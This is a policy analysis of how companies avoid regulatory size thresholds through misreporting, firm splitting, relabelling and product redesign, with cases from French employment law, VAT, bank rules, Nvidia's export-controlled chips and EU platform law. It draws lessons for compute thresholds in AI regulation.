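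Growth rates also suggest a modest effect. Of the firms with 46 to 49 employees in 2015, 39% had at least 50 three years later, while 48% of those with 56 to 59 had reached 60. For 2019 to 2022, the share reaching 50 rose to 47%, but firms of other sizes also grew faster, and Mikayelyan and colleagues attribute the rise more to the strong job market than to the law. They also looked for signs that firms approaching 50 employees had replaced workers with machines, relied on interns and apprentices (whom the count excludes) or joined a group of companies, and found none. They lacked the data to test subcontracting, which earlier French research had linked to the thresholds.

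Their data end in 2022, but a firm that first crossed the threshold in 2020 would not complete its five years until the end of 2024. So nobody has yet measured whether firms stay above the threshold for all five years or deliberately drop below it for a year to restart the count. A legislator copying the rule would most want to know about the second response.

### Tax lines in Britain and Spain

A British business must register for value-added tax (VAT) once its taxable sales over twelve months pass a threshold, which was £85,000 when Liu, Lockwood and colleagues published *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* (2021). Once registered, a hairdresser who takes £85,000 a year from the public and cannot raise her prices would owe a sixth of it, about £14,000, at the standard rate of 20%, minus any VAT she had paid on supplies. Relative to the size of the business, that is a far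 larger jump than the French one.

Liu and colleagues linked VAT and corporation tax records for almost a million companies from 2004 to 2015 and found a clear surplus of companies just below the VAT registration threshold. In an average year, though, 43% of the companies below the threshold were registered anyway. Some were below it only because a bad year had followed a good one, but most of the evidence suggests that companies chose to be registered, since almost half of those registered below the threshold in 2004 were still registered and below it three years later.

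A registered business can reclaim the VAT on what it buys. If its customers are registered too, they can reclaim the VAT it charges them, so the tax costs them nothing. A web designer who works for large companies therefore gains from registering at any size, while a hairdresser, whose customers can't reclaim the tax, loses. As this would predict, companies in the records registered voluntarily more often when they spent more on supplies, sold less to the public and faced weaker competition. Among companies with little reason to register, the excess just below the registration threshold was larger for those that sold mostly to the public or had few supplies to reclaim tax on.

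Liu and colleagues found suggestive evidence that some companies stayed below the VAT threshold by underreporting sales, but they did not measure how many did this and how many turned work away instead. Their estimate of bunching is a lower bound, because they had to use turnover from corporation tax records, which includes exports and other sales that don't count towards the threshold.

Spain's tax authority has a Large Taxpayers Unit that monitors firms reporting more than €6 million in revenue. These firms face the same tax rates and rules as smaller ones, but can expect closer scrutiny. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that firms nonetheless bunched just below the threshold. The bunching was larger in industries where sales leave more of a paper trail, such as invoices that inspectors can check against the buyer's books. Extra inspectors can find less where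 there are few records, so firms there have less reason to avoid them.

The extra attention would have taken only some of an honest firm's time. Firms gained from avoiding it mainly because of what inspectors might find, so under-reported sales are the more likely explanation for most of the Spanish cluster, although a firm that disliked inspectors could also have held back real sales. An exemption from oversight is therefore most valuable to the firms that most need it. A size limit on audits or incident reporting in AI law would have the same weakness if developers reported their own size.

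### Banks and small listed companies

In finance, regulators check the numbers more closely. Under the US Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, a bank with more than $10 billion in assets had to run its own stress tests (simulations of how it would fare in a severe recession), answer to examiners from a new consumer protection bureau and accept a cap on its debit card fees. Above $50 billion, it also faced the Federal Reserve's own stress tests and had to write a plan for winding itself up. In 2018 Congress raised the $50 billion limit to as much as $250 billion.

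Supervisors receive a bank's balance sheet every quarter, so a bank usually can't report that it is below a size limit without actually staying below it. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds*, found that after the Act banks just below a limit slowed the growth of their assets and loans. This was a real change in their business, and borrowers may have borne part of the burden. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2022), in *Regulatory Asset Thresholds and Acquisition Activity in the Banking Industry*, found that banks approaching a limit became more likely to buy other banks.

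The two findings are compatible. A bank is worst off just above a notch, so one with $9.5 billion of assets can sensibly either stay below the threshold or buy a competitor and grow to $13 billion, where the new costs are spread over a larger business. A threshold can therefore slow the growth of some firms and speed up the growth of others, and a researcher who counted only the firms that stayed below it would miss the second group.

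*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) uses the clustering of banks below size limits to estimate the cost of regulation. The estimated costs were substantial, but well below those the banks had reported. Banks have an obvious reason to exaggerate these costs when they lobby, but not when they decide how large to grow. Industry estimates of the AI Act's costs should be treated with the same caution.

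The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a response to the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an auditor vouch for them. Regulators let companies with a public float below $75 million put this off, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor requirement. Public float is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, so a company can reduce it without changing its staff or sales.

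Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and cut the number of shares held by outsiders, compared with similar companies that had no exemption to protect. The exempt companies also released more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which tend to push down the share price. These last two responses are closer to changes in reporting than to real changes, although a company that talks down its own share price also imposes a real loss on anyone who sells.

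In *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, Iliev (2010) compared companies on either side of the limit. Some might have adjusted their float to avoid the rule, so he used their float from before it took effect. Companies that had to comply reported earnings more cautiously, as Congress had hoped, but compliance cost enough to lower the market value of small firms on balance. Many of these companies therefore had good reason to avoid the rule even if they had nothing to hide.

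Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, studied several float limits that American regulators introduced between 1992 and 2012 and found companies bunching below them. From this bunching, they estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed company about 4% of its market value. They concluded, however, that these costs explain only a small part of the long fall in the number of listed companies in the United States. The rules seem to have affected the behaviour of companies near a limit much more than the number of companies that chose to be public.

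### What the cases have in common

| Line | Who supplies the number | What firms did | Real or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: 50 employees | Employer, on a form that the tax office rarely checks | Clustered at 49 | Spike reported; a modest excess at 30 to 49 may be real |
| UK: VAT threshold | Company, subject to tax audit | Clustered below, though 43% of those below registered anyway | Both, in unknown shares |
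| Spain: €6 million revenue | Company, subject to tax audit | Clustered below | Probably reported, for the most part |
| US: $10 billion and $50 billion in bank assets | Bank, under regular supervision | Slowed down, or grew past the line by merger | Mostly real |
| US: $75 million public float | Company, using a public share price | Invested less, returned cash, released bad news | Both |

Firms tended to choose the easiest response that the authorities would let pass. French employers reported different headcounts to the tax office and the social security system in the same year, and their duties depended on the number that nobody checked. American banks couldn't do that, so they changed their growth plans instead. Better checking therefore replaces some false reports with real changes rather than ending avoidance. Some of those changes, such as a bank making fewer loans, may harm the public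 more than the false reports would have.

The responses also came from firms that were already near a threshold, and many firms in that position crossed it. In the French tax returns, even with the misreporting, about 550 manufacturers a year moved from below 50 employees to 50 or more, compared with about 700 that passed 48. The VAT threshold had the largest jump relative to the size of the business, but whether it mattered to a company still depended on what the company sold and to whom. A developer whose customers want documented models is in the same position as the web designer, so a regulator who sees it comply while below a threshold should not conclude that the threshold is too low.

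The French case is the most useful warning for AI because developers, like the French employers, calculate their own totals under rules that are hard to apply. The French researchers could catch the employers only because a second agency had collected the same information for another purpose. For a training run, the nearest equivalent is a cloud company's billing record, and a developer that owns its data centre may have no outside record.

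## Splitting companies and relabelling activities: evidence from tax, employment and merger law

The French employers who declared 49 staff when they had 52 gave a false number, but a company can sometimes get an exemption with accurate numbers. It can move part of its business into a new legal entity or record the same activity under another heading, while its staff and products stay much the same. Some of these moves are lawful and others are evasion, and an official often has to investigate the business to tell which.

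### One company becomes several

Japan introduced a value-added tax of 3% in April 1989. To win over small businesses, the government offered a simpler calculation to companies with annual sales of up to 500 million yen (about $3.3 million). Instead of subtracting the tax it had paid to suppliers, a company in most industries could assume that taxed purchases made up 80% of its sales, and so pay tax equal to 0.6% of sales.

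That assumption let many companies keep some of the tax they collected. A company with sales of 500 million yen and actual purchases of 65% of sales collected 15 million yen in tax from customers, paid 9.75 million in tax to suppliers and owed the government 3 million. It kept the remaining 2.25 million yen, about $15,000, every year. A company with sales of a billion yen got nothing, but if it split into two equal companies, they kept 4.5 million between them.

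*The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (Onji, 2009) describes this as large firms masquerading as many small ones, and reports that companies clustered just below the line after the tax arrived. A 2006 draft used data on about 14,800 companies a year, all in groups headed by listed firms. The density of companies at the line was 12% higher in 1990 than in 1988, and changes in the companies' age, industry or location explained almost none of the rise. Companies with sales between 560 million and 1.08 billion yen, which gain most from splitting in two, became rarer.

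Companies that turned away sales or hid them could have produced part of that pattern, so Onji also examined 7,619 subsidiaries founded between 1985 and 1998. The share of new subsidiaries that were small rose once the scheme was on its way, as it should have if groups were splitting to save tax. He estimates that the tax accounted for 10.7% to 12.7% of the subsidiaries founded between July 1988 and March 1991, with the response peaking 8 to 16 months after the tax took effect. These estimates assume that nothing else made new subsidiaries smaller during Japan's boom of the late 1980s. The response was concentrated in groups with smaller parents, for whom $15,000 mattered more, which supports the tax explanation.

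The trucking group S-Line changed very little to qualify. In November 1988, as the tax bill was passing the lower house, it founded a subsidiary with the same representative, telephone number and address as an existing one. Together, the two had sales of 529 million yen that year, so a single company would have been over the threshold. Another subsidiary, founded in 1990, merged into the older company in 1994, after the government had made the scheme less generous. Onji estimates that the three companies' tax gain was about $93,000 over three years.

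Japanese law had a rule against such splits, but it covered only new companies that the parent had funded with assets instead of cash and that related parties closely held. Even then, a subsidiary in a different industry soon counted as separate. Some AI laws have tighter rules. California's revenue test, for example, includes affiliates' revenue. Splitting a company also doesn't help it avoid a compute threshold like the EU's, which applies to each model.

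Company splitting did modest damage in Japan. It cost the government about 22 billion yen in 1990, or 0.5% of the tax's receipts. The waste from awkward company structures was probably smaller still, because no rational company would spend more on a split than it saved in tax. Groups often split off transport units, which can run fairly independently of a factory.

### Spending and workers under another name

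China taxes companies that qualify as high-tech at 15% instead of the standard 25%. To qualify, a company must spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development (R&D), which since 2008 has been 3% for large companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 6% for small ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. The R&D shares of companies of each size bunched at their own minimum and not at the other two. Large foreign-owned companies showed no clear bunching until a 2008 reform ended the low tax rates they already had.

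Chinese accounting rules count research as an administrative expense, alongside office salaries and business travel, so a company can easily relabel a travel bill as research without changing the total. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that, at the threshold for large companies, other administrative expenses dropped by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending a company needed to qualify. Small and medium-sized companies showed similar drops at their own thresholds, which makes it hard to attribute them to some general feature of research-heavy firms.

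They fitted a model to these patterns and estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research spending on average. The share was 4.3% for a company near the bottom of the range and 42.3% for one near the top. Companies with poor research prospects relabelled more, because real research would have cost them more.

Relabelling made up a larger share of the increase in reported research spending than of the total. Suppose a company would have spent 100 on research without the tax break. Among companies that moved to qualify, the median rise in real spending was 16.4%, which would take this company to about 116. If that is 75.8% of the reported total, the company reports about 154, and relabelling makes up 37 of the extra 54, more than two-thirds. This is a rough estimate because it combines a median with an average. Some of the drop in other expenses may also have come from better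 bookkeeping, but when Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was real, their other estimates hardly changed.

Employers can relabel people in the same way. An American company owes payroll taxes, unemployment insurance contributions and often overtime for an employee, but not for an independent contractor. The legal tests depend heavily on how much control the company has over the work. A courier firm that rewrites its drivers' contracts to call them contractors, but still controls their routes and hours, is breaking the law. A 2000 study for the US Department of Labor by the consultancy Planmatics found that 10% to 30% of employers audited in nine states had misclassified some workers. Auditors often choose employers they already suspect, so the share among all employers was probably lower. The figures also exclude employers who lawfully moved work to genuine contractors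 to avoid the same costs.

### Mergers that nobody had to report

Since 1976, companies planning a large merger in the United States have had to notify the antitrust agencies beforehand. Before that, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, rivals often merged quietly, hoping their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time anyone noticed. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* recounts that in 2001 the minimum size for reporting rose from $15 million to $50 million, and another trigger, based on the percentage of shares bought, was removed. Notifications fell by about 70%.

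The change removed only the duty to notify. Mergers that harmed competition were still illegal at any size, and the agencies could still challenge them. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compares newly exempt mergers with those that had to be reported both before and after the change. It also compares mergers between competitors with other mergers. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of that rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny.

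Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* disputes what this shows. Small mergers might have become more common for other reasons, such as cheap credit, although that should also have increased mergers between companies that did not compete. The stronger objection is that a rise in mergers does not prove harm to customers. Later research on dialysis clinics, summarized by Microeconomic Insights, found evidence of harm. Exempt mergers almost completely escaped enforcement and made care worse, while the agencies policed reported mergers effectively. Requiring every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 to be reported would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million.

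These companies went ahead with deals they would probably not have attempted if they had expected a review, and they had no need to disguise anything. If the European Commission learns about models mainly from notifications, its power to designate a model below the 10^25 threshold may deter developers as little as the American agencies' power to challenge unreported mergers deterred these companies.

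### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

Some AI companies have changed how they structure deals. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, a start-up with its own language models and a chatbot called Pi, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, enlarged the start-up's credit line and paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. Inflection remained a separate company and kept Pi. Under American merger filing rules, hiring people does not count as an acquisition, and a non-exclusive licence usually doesn't either.

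The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) nevertheless treated the deal as a merger. UK law asks whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, and defines an enterprise by its business activities rather than by the legal entity that carries them out. Buying equipment or hiring staff on the open market does not count. In the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft argued that it had only hired staff on the open market, since each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer, no offer depended on how many others accepted, and Inflection could still sell its technology to anyone.

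The CMA replied that Microsoft had acquired a working team, with shared know-how and established projects, that could start on Microsoft's products immediately. It considered the team enough to count as an enterprise, and the licence reinforced that conclusion. It also noted that the agreement to waive legal claims had been a precondition for the job offers, so the hires were less independent of one another than Microsoft suggested.

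The deal nearly fell outside the CMA's reach because Inflection's sales were too low for the turnover test. The CMA used another test, under which the two businesses must together supply at least a quarter of some product in the UK. It counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's influence over its developer, OpenAI. On that basis Microsoft and Inflection together had 60% to 70% of visits to chatbot websites, with Inflection contributing at most 5%. In September 2024, nearly six months after the team moved to Microsoft, the CMA cleared the deal because Pi had few users and competitors could easily copy its features.

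Elsewhere, Inflection's small size protected the deal. Seven EU countries had asked the European Commission to examine it, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that a national authority can't refer a merger it has no power to review itself. Germany's competition authority concluded that the hiring amounted to a merger, but Inflection did too little business in Germany for the authority to intervene.

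Microsoft told the CMA that it did not want to buy Inflection outright because it already had a chatbot and had no use for Pi's users or brand. It said it licensed the technology so that its new employees could use what they knew without being sued. The CMA also heard that the team wanted to keep building consumer products with Microsoft's resources, while the rest of Inflection turned to business customers. The CMA found the evidence broadly consistent with these explanations, but some of Microsoft's internal documents suggested additional motives, which the published decision omits. The decision therefore establishes that the deal was a merger in substance, but not that Microsoft chose its form to avoid review.

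Other companies have made similar deals. In August 2024 Google hired the founders and some of the researchers of the chatbot company Character.AI, and took a non-exclusive licence to its models. Character.AI said it would rely more on other companies' models and concentrate on its own product. In July 2025 Google hired the chief executive and several engineers of Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, and licensed its technology. Nvidia did much the same with the chip designer Groq that December, and Groq said it would continue as an independent company.

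The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the Federal Trade Commission was examining whether Microsoft had structured its deal with Inflection to avoid a merger review. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining the same question about Google's deal with Character.AI.

Partnerships that leave a start-up's team in place have fared better with the CMA. The CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) found that Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral did not qualify for investigation as a merger. Its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) reached the same conclusion in March 2025, after 15 months. The law firm Macfarlanes observes in *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* that the terms of the partnership changed during the investigation, potentially in response to it.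 A long inquiry can thus give companies time to adjust an arrangement before the regulator decides whether the law covers it.

### Why a new label is cheap, and what makes it expensive

By splitting in two, a Japanese company with a billion yen in sales could qualify for the simplified tax without giving up half its customers. It paid a registration tax of as little as 150,000 yen, about $1,000, and had to run a second company. In China, relabelling cost companies on average only 9.8% of what they saved by not doing the research. In both cases the business keeps its revenue, and it can also reverse a split once the benefit shrinks, as S-Line did by merging in 1994.

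Chen and colleagues estimate that companies could easily overstate their research by a little, but that larger overstatements were much harder, so most companies that relabelled also did some extra research. Splitting has a similar limit. Industries with more to gain from Japan's simplified tax did not respond more strongly, and Onji suspects that their businesses were harder to divide.

Audits make relabelling harder. A Chinese company had to apply for high-tech status and undergo a special audit, so officials could concentrate on a limited number of applicants. Chen and colleagues compared this scheme with an American-style tax credit, which any company doing research could claim. For the same increase in real research, the credit would cost the government far less tax revenue if nobody relabelled, the same if companies relabelled about 14% of the research they reported, and about 1.7 times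 as much if they relabelled 24%. Heavier relabelling is more likely under the credit because auditors have to cover every claimant. Outside records also make cheating harder. The Chinese tax authority holds invoices from a company's suppliers and customers, and Chen and colleagues found no sign that companies had understated their sales to qualify.

A company may also have to compensate people who lose out when it relabels an activity. A misclassified driver who loses overtime pay and unemployment insurance has a reason to complain, and a successful complaint can make the employer liable for years of unpaid tax and wages. Inflection's shareholders could have sued over the loss of the team, so Microsoft had to pay them. Microsoft also had no guarantee of how many employees would accept its offers, and its non-exclusive licence left Inflection free to sell the same technology to Microsoft's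 competitors. Such a deal would be a poor substitute for a merger if a company wanted exclusive control of a product.

Some labels in AI law have no such counterparty. Suppose a developer records part of a training run as a separate experiment, so that its compute doesn't count towards a threshold. The developer's cloud provider bills the same hours, its staff earn the same pay and its investors own the same model. They lose nothing and have little reason to object, so the regulator would have to find the error itself.

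## Redesigning products to fit a legal category: cars, chips and online platforms

Carmakers and chip designers have changed their products to fit a legal category. They went further than S-Line, which split its trucking business in two but still provided customers with the same trucks. Their redesigns are the closest precedent for a developer that alters an AI model, or how it releases one, to qualify for an exemption. There is less doubt about what these firms did than about the headcounts of French employers, because anyone can weigh a car or look up a chip's specifications.

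### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan has regulated the fuel economy of cars since 1979, with targets that fall in steps as weight rises. Under the schedule in force in the early 2000s, a car weighing 1,510 kg had to travel 13 km on a litre of fuel, while one weighing 1,520 kg needed only 10.5 km. A carmaker had to meet the average of the targets for all the cars it sold, so adding 10 kg to a car just below a weight threshold made the average easier to reach.

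Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined the weight of every version of every new car on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013, up to 1,700 versions a year. They grouped the versions into 10 kg bins and found more than twice as many in each bin where an easier target began as in the bins around it. There were 3.75 times as many at 1,520 kg as their fitted curve predicted, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kg. The surplus was confined to the bins where easier targets began, so carmakers must have been able to control weight very finely.

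In 2009 the government introduced a new schedule with more and narrower steps, and the clusters moved to the new steps. A preference for round numbers or a popular chassis size could produce clusters, but would not explain why they moved with the schedule. The carmakers adjusted their cars well before 2015, when they had to meet the new targets. A subsidy that began in 2009 and used the same steps gave them a more immediate reason.

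Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers had made about 10% of the versions heavier, by 110 kg on average. They treat this as a lower bound, because they assumed that no car had moved up by more than one step. The policy was meant to save fuel, but heavier cars burn more of it and are more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee put the cost of the additional deaths at about $2,000 for each heavier car, valuing a life at $9.3 million. Their data cover versions rather than sales, but if the heavier versions sold about as well as the others, they made up about a tenth of the 5 million cars sold each year, and the cost comes to about $1 billion a year.

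The steps did serve a purpose, because a single target for all cars would have forced makers of large cars to make much more expensive improvements than makers of small ones. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, when carmakers could not trade credits with one another, targets based on weight were more efficient than a single target, even after allowing for the added weight. A single target with trading was more efficient still.

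### Ford's disposable seats

The United States charges a 25% duty on imported vans designed to carry goods and 2.5% on vehicles designed mainly to carry people. In 2009 Ford began importing a small van, the Transit Connect, from its factory in Turkey. Customers had ordered two-seat cargo vans, but every van arrived with a second row of seats and seat belts. Before the vans left the port, a contractor removed the rear seats, sent them for recycling or disposal and bolted a steel panel over the rear footwell. This cost hundreds of dollars a van and saved thousands in duty.

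The importer in the court record is Ford, although Yew and colleagues attribute the seat removal to Chrysler and its "2001 mini-cruiser". According to the Federal Circuit's decision in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019), Ford also made the seats cheaper in stages. It first took out the headrests and the folding mechanism. Later it removed more than half the wires supporting a passenger's back, switched to a cheaper fabric and stopped painting the visible metal. US Customs found that removing the seat took less than a minute.

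Customs opened an investigation in 2012 and ruled a year later that the vans were cargo vehicles. Ford sued and won in the trade court in 2017. Officials classify goods by their condition on arrival, a long-standing rule that the Supreme Court restated in 1912, and these vans had arrived with seats. The trade court called Ford's approach legitimate tariff engineering, meaning the lawful design of a product to qualify for a lower duty.

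The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, reversed that decision in 2019. The lower duty applies to vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", and the judges held that this wording made the vans' intended use relevant. They could establish that use without relying on what happened after the vans arrived. Before it built the vans, Ford had agreed with the contractor to discard every second-row seat, and it marketed them as cargo vans in its brochures. The judges gave this evidence more weight than the van's body and chassis, which favoured Ford because a passenger version shared them.

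The court did not decide the government's alternative claim that the seats were "a disguise or artifice", so its ruling depends on the wording of one tariff category and does not forbid companies to design goods for a lower duty. In June 2020 the Supreme Court declined to hear Ford's appeal (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*). In March 2024, 15 years after the first imports, Ford agreed to pay $365 million (Justice Department, *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M*). The settlement also covered claims that Ford had understated the value of some vans, and it involved no finding of liability. Ford had imported more than 160,000 Transit Connects by August 2013, according to UPI (2024).

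### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department required companies to obtain a licence before exporting advanced AI chips to China, and it expected to refuse most applications. The rule covered a chip only if it exceeded both of two limits. The first was a processing performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can carry out per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scored 4,992. The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for data moving between the chip and other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

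Nvidia needed to get below only one of the limits. By November 2022, a month after the rule, it was selling Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 GB/s and its processing unchanged. Nvidia had some warning, because the government had restricted its best chips by letter in August. It said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. By March 2023 it had slowed the links of the newer H100 to make the H800, whose processing score was more than three times the processing limit.

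| Chip | Processing performance | Links to other chips | Memory speed | Limits when Nvidia offered it to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | about 2,000 GB/s | Over both 2022 limits (4,800 and 600 GB/s) |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | about 2,000 GB/s | Under the 2022 limit on links |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | about 3,350 GB/s | Over both 2022 limits |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | about 3,350 GB/s | Under the 2022 limit on links |
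| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | about 4,000 GB/s | Under the 2023 limit of 2,400 for chips of its density |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | Needs a licence; eligible for case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The slower links were a manageable handicap. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and described how it adapted its software to the slower links.

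In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test and required a licence for any chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. It also added a measure of performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from selling several small, powerful chips to do the work of one large one. A chip scoring between 2,400 and 4,800 escaped the controls only if its density was below 1.6, and one scoring between 1,600 and 2,400 only if its density was below 3.2. Chips scoring less than 1,600 were not controlled.

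Within weeks of the new rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis had published specifications for three new Nvidia chips for China, each just under a different limit. The H20 scored 2,368, which is 1.3% below the limit of 2,400. The L20 had a density of about 3.1, against a limit of 3.2, and the L2 scored 1,544, against a limit of 1,600. Economists need data on thousands of taxpayers to detect bunching, but the timing of these three chips, and the fact that Nvidia had only one reason to make them, leave little doubt that it designed them to fit the rule.

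The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing power, but its memory was faster, and its links ran at the full 900 GB/s because the rule no longer counted link speed. Training a large model depends heavily on processing power, while the speed at which a trained model writes answers often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for running trained models, a use that grew in importance over the following year as developers released models that reason at length before answering.

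Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI work in China, she would control it "the very next day". But the government did not control Nvidia's H20 until 16 months later, in April 2025, when the Trump administration told the company that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link speeds. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. Three months later the administration assured the company that it could resume sales, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

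### The chip rules in late 2026

The government has since stopped relying on weaker versions made for China. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an unmodified chip with almost seven times the H20's processing score, in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau now reviews export license applications case by case for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Previously, it refused them by default.

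These limits correspond roughly to the H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The MI325X scores about 20,900, less than 1% below the limit. The chip was already on sale in 2024, and officials chose a limit that would include it, so its closeness to the limit doesn't show that AMD designed it to fit. Anyone looking for AI models just under a compute threshold will likewise need to know whether the model or the threshold came first.

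The Bureau of Industry and Security also limited case-by-case review to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule, so a chip newly designed to score 20,999 would not qualify. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that exports of H200s to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licences that the Chinese government grants case by case. Most of the chips that Washington has licensed for the two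 companies must stay outside mainland China.

In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licence records showing that the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that exporters had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). It was unclear how many had arrived. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Under case-by-case review, Nvidia's access to China depends less on fitting a specification than on decisions in Washington and Beijing. This removes most of the reward for redesigning chips, but it gives companies a reason to lobby the officials who decide.

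### Three Safaris and 41 million Telegram users

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest online services to meet extra obligations, such as making it easier for users to choose a competitor's product. The European Commission presumes that a service is large enough if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, and belongs to a company above a certain size. When Apple reported its services in 2023, it argued that Safari was three separate browsers, for the iPhone, the iPad and the Mac. Counted separately, only the iPhone version would have been over the threshold.

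The Commission rejected the argument that September. It found that people used Safari for the same purpose on every device, and quoted Apple's advertising: "Same Safari. Different device." The Act also forbids companies from splitting up a service to stay below the thresholds. Apple had not changed its browser, so the dispute was only about how to count it.

In April 2024, after an investigation, the Commission also designated the iPad's operating system, even though it had fewer than the threshold of 45 million users. It had 11 times the required number of business users, and the Commission expected the number of ordinary users to rise. This is the nearest precedent for the Commission's power to designate an AI model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The process took almost eight months, even though the Commission was already regulating Apple.

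A second law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, pay for independent audits and accept direct supervision by the Commission. Platforms count their own users. In February 2024 the messaging service Telegram reported 41 million. In August it said only that it had "significantly fewer" than 45 million. Telegram counts only users of the parts of its service that it considers an online platform under the Act, so its figure is hard to compare with its total number of users.

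That month, the Financial Times reported that the Commission's technical staff were examining whether Telegram had given an accurate figure. The Commission said it could designate the company based on its own calculations, but a year later it had not done so. Telegram's figure may have been correct, or the Commission may have lacked the evidence to replace it.

The fashion retailer Zalando had less success with a similar argument. The Commission counted more than 83 million users, but Zalando said the right figure was about 30 million because the Act applied only to the part of its site where other companies sell goods. In September 2025, the EU's General Court sided with the Commission, ruling that it could count all visitors because Zalando could not show which of them had seen other companies' goods. The missing data weakened Zalando's case because the Commission already had a total to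 work from, whereas in Telegram's case the company itself held the missing data.

### Speed, distance and what the products kept

Nvidia had a new product ready within weeks of each rule, while the Commerce Department took a year to close the first gap and about a year and a half to act on the H20. In the meantime, Nvidia could sell as many of the chips as customers would buy. Customs took almost three years to open an investigation into Ford. A company with good engineers can start redesigning as soon as it sees a draft rule, whereas regulators have to gather evidence, draft a rule and defend it, and can rarely start before the product appears.

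Products usually ended up close to the limit if their makers could control the relevant number precisely and valued each extra unit. The H20 was 1.3% below its limit of 2,400, and the Japanese cars were within 10 kg of theirs. The A800 was an exception. Its links came in units of 50 GB/s, so Nvidia could have gone up to 550 GB/s and still been exempt, but it stopped at 400. A regulator who looks only for products just under a limit will miss some that were designed to stay under it. An AI developer can choose when to stop a training run, so it could probably get as close to a compute threshold as Nvidia did with the H20.

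The products kept more or less of what the law was trying to restrict depending on what the law measured. Measuring the wrong thing weakened these laws more than setting the limit at the wrong level. Ford's vans carried as much cargo as they would have without the seats. The H800 kept all of the H100's processing power and lost more than half of its link speed. The H20 lost 85% of the H100's processing power but kept the full link speed and had faster memory, and the 2023 rule limited only processing power. The Japanese cars became worse by the government's own standard, because the government wanted to reduce fuel use but gave heavier cars an easier target.

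### Building to the specification

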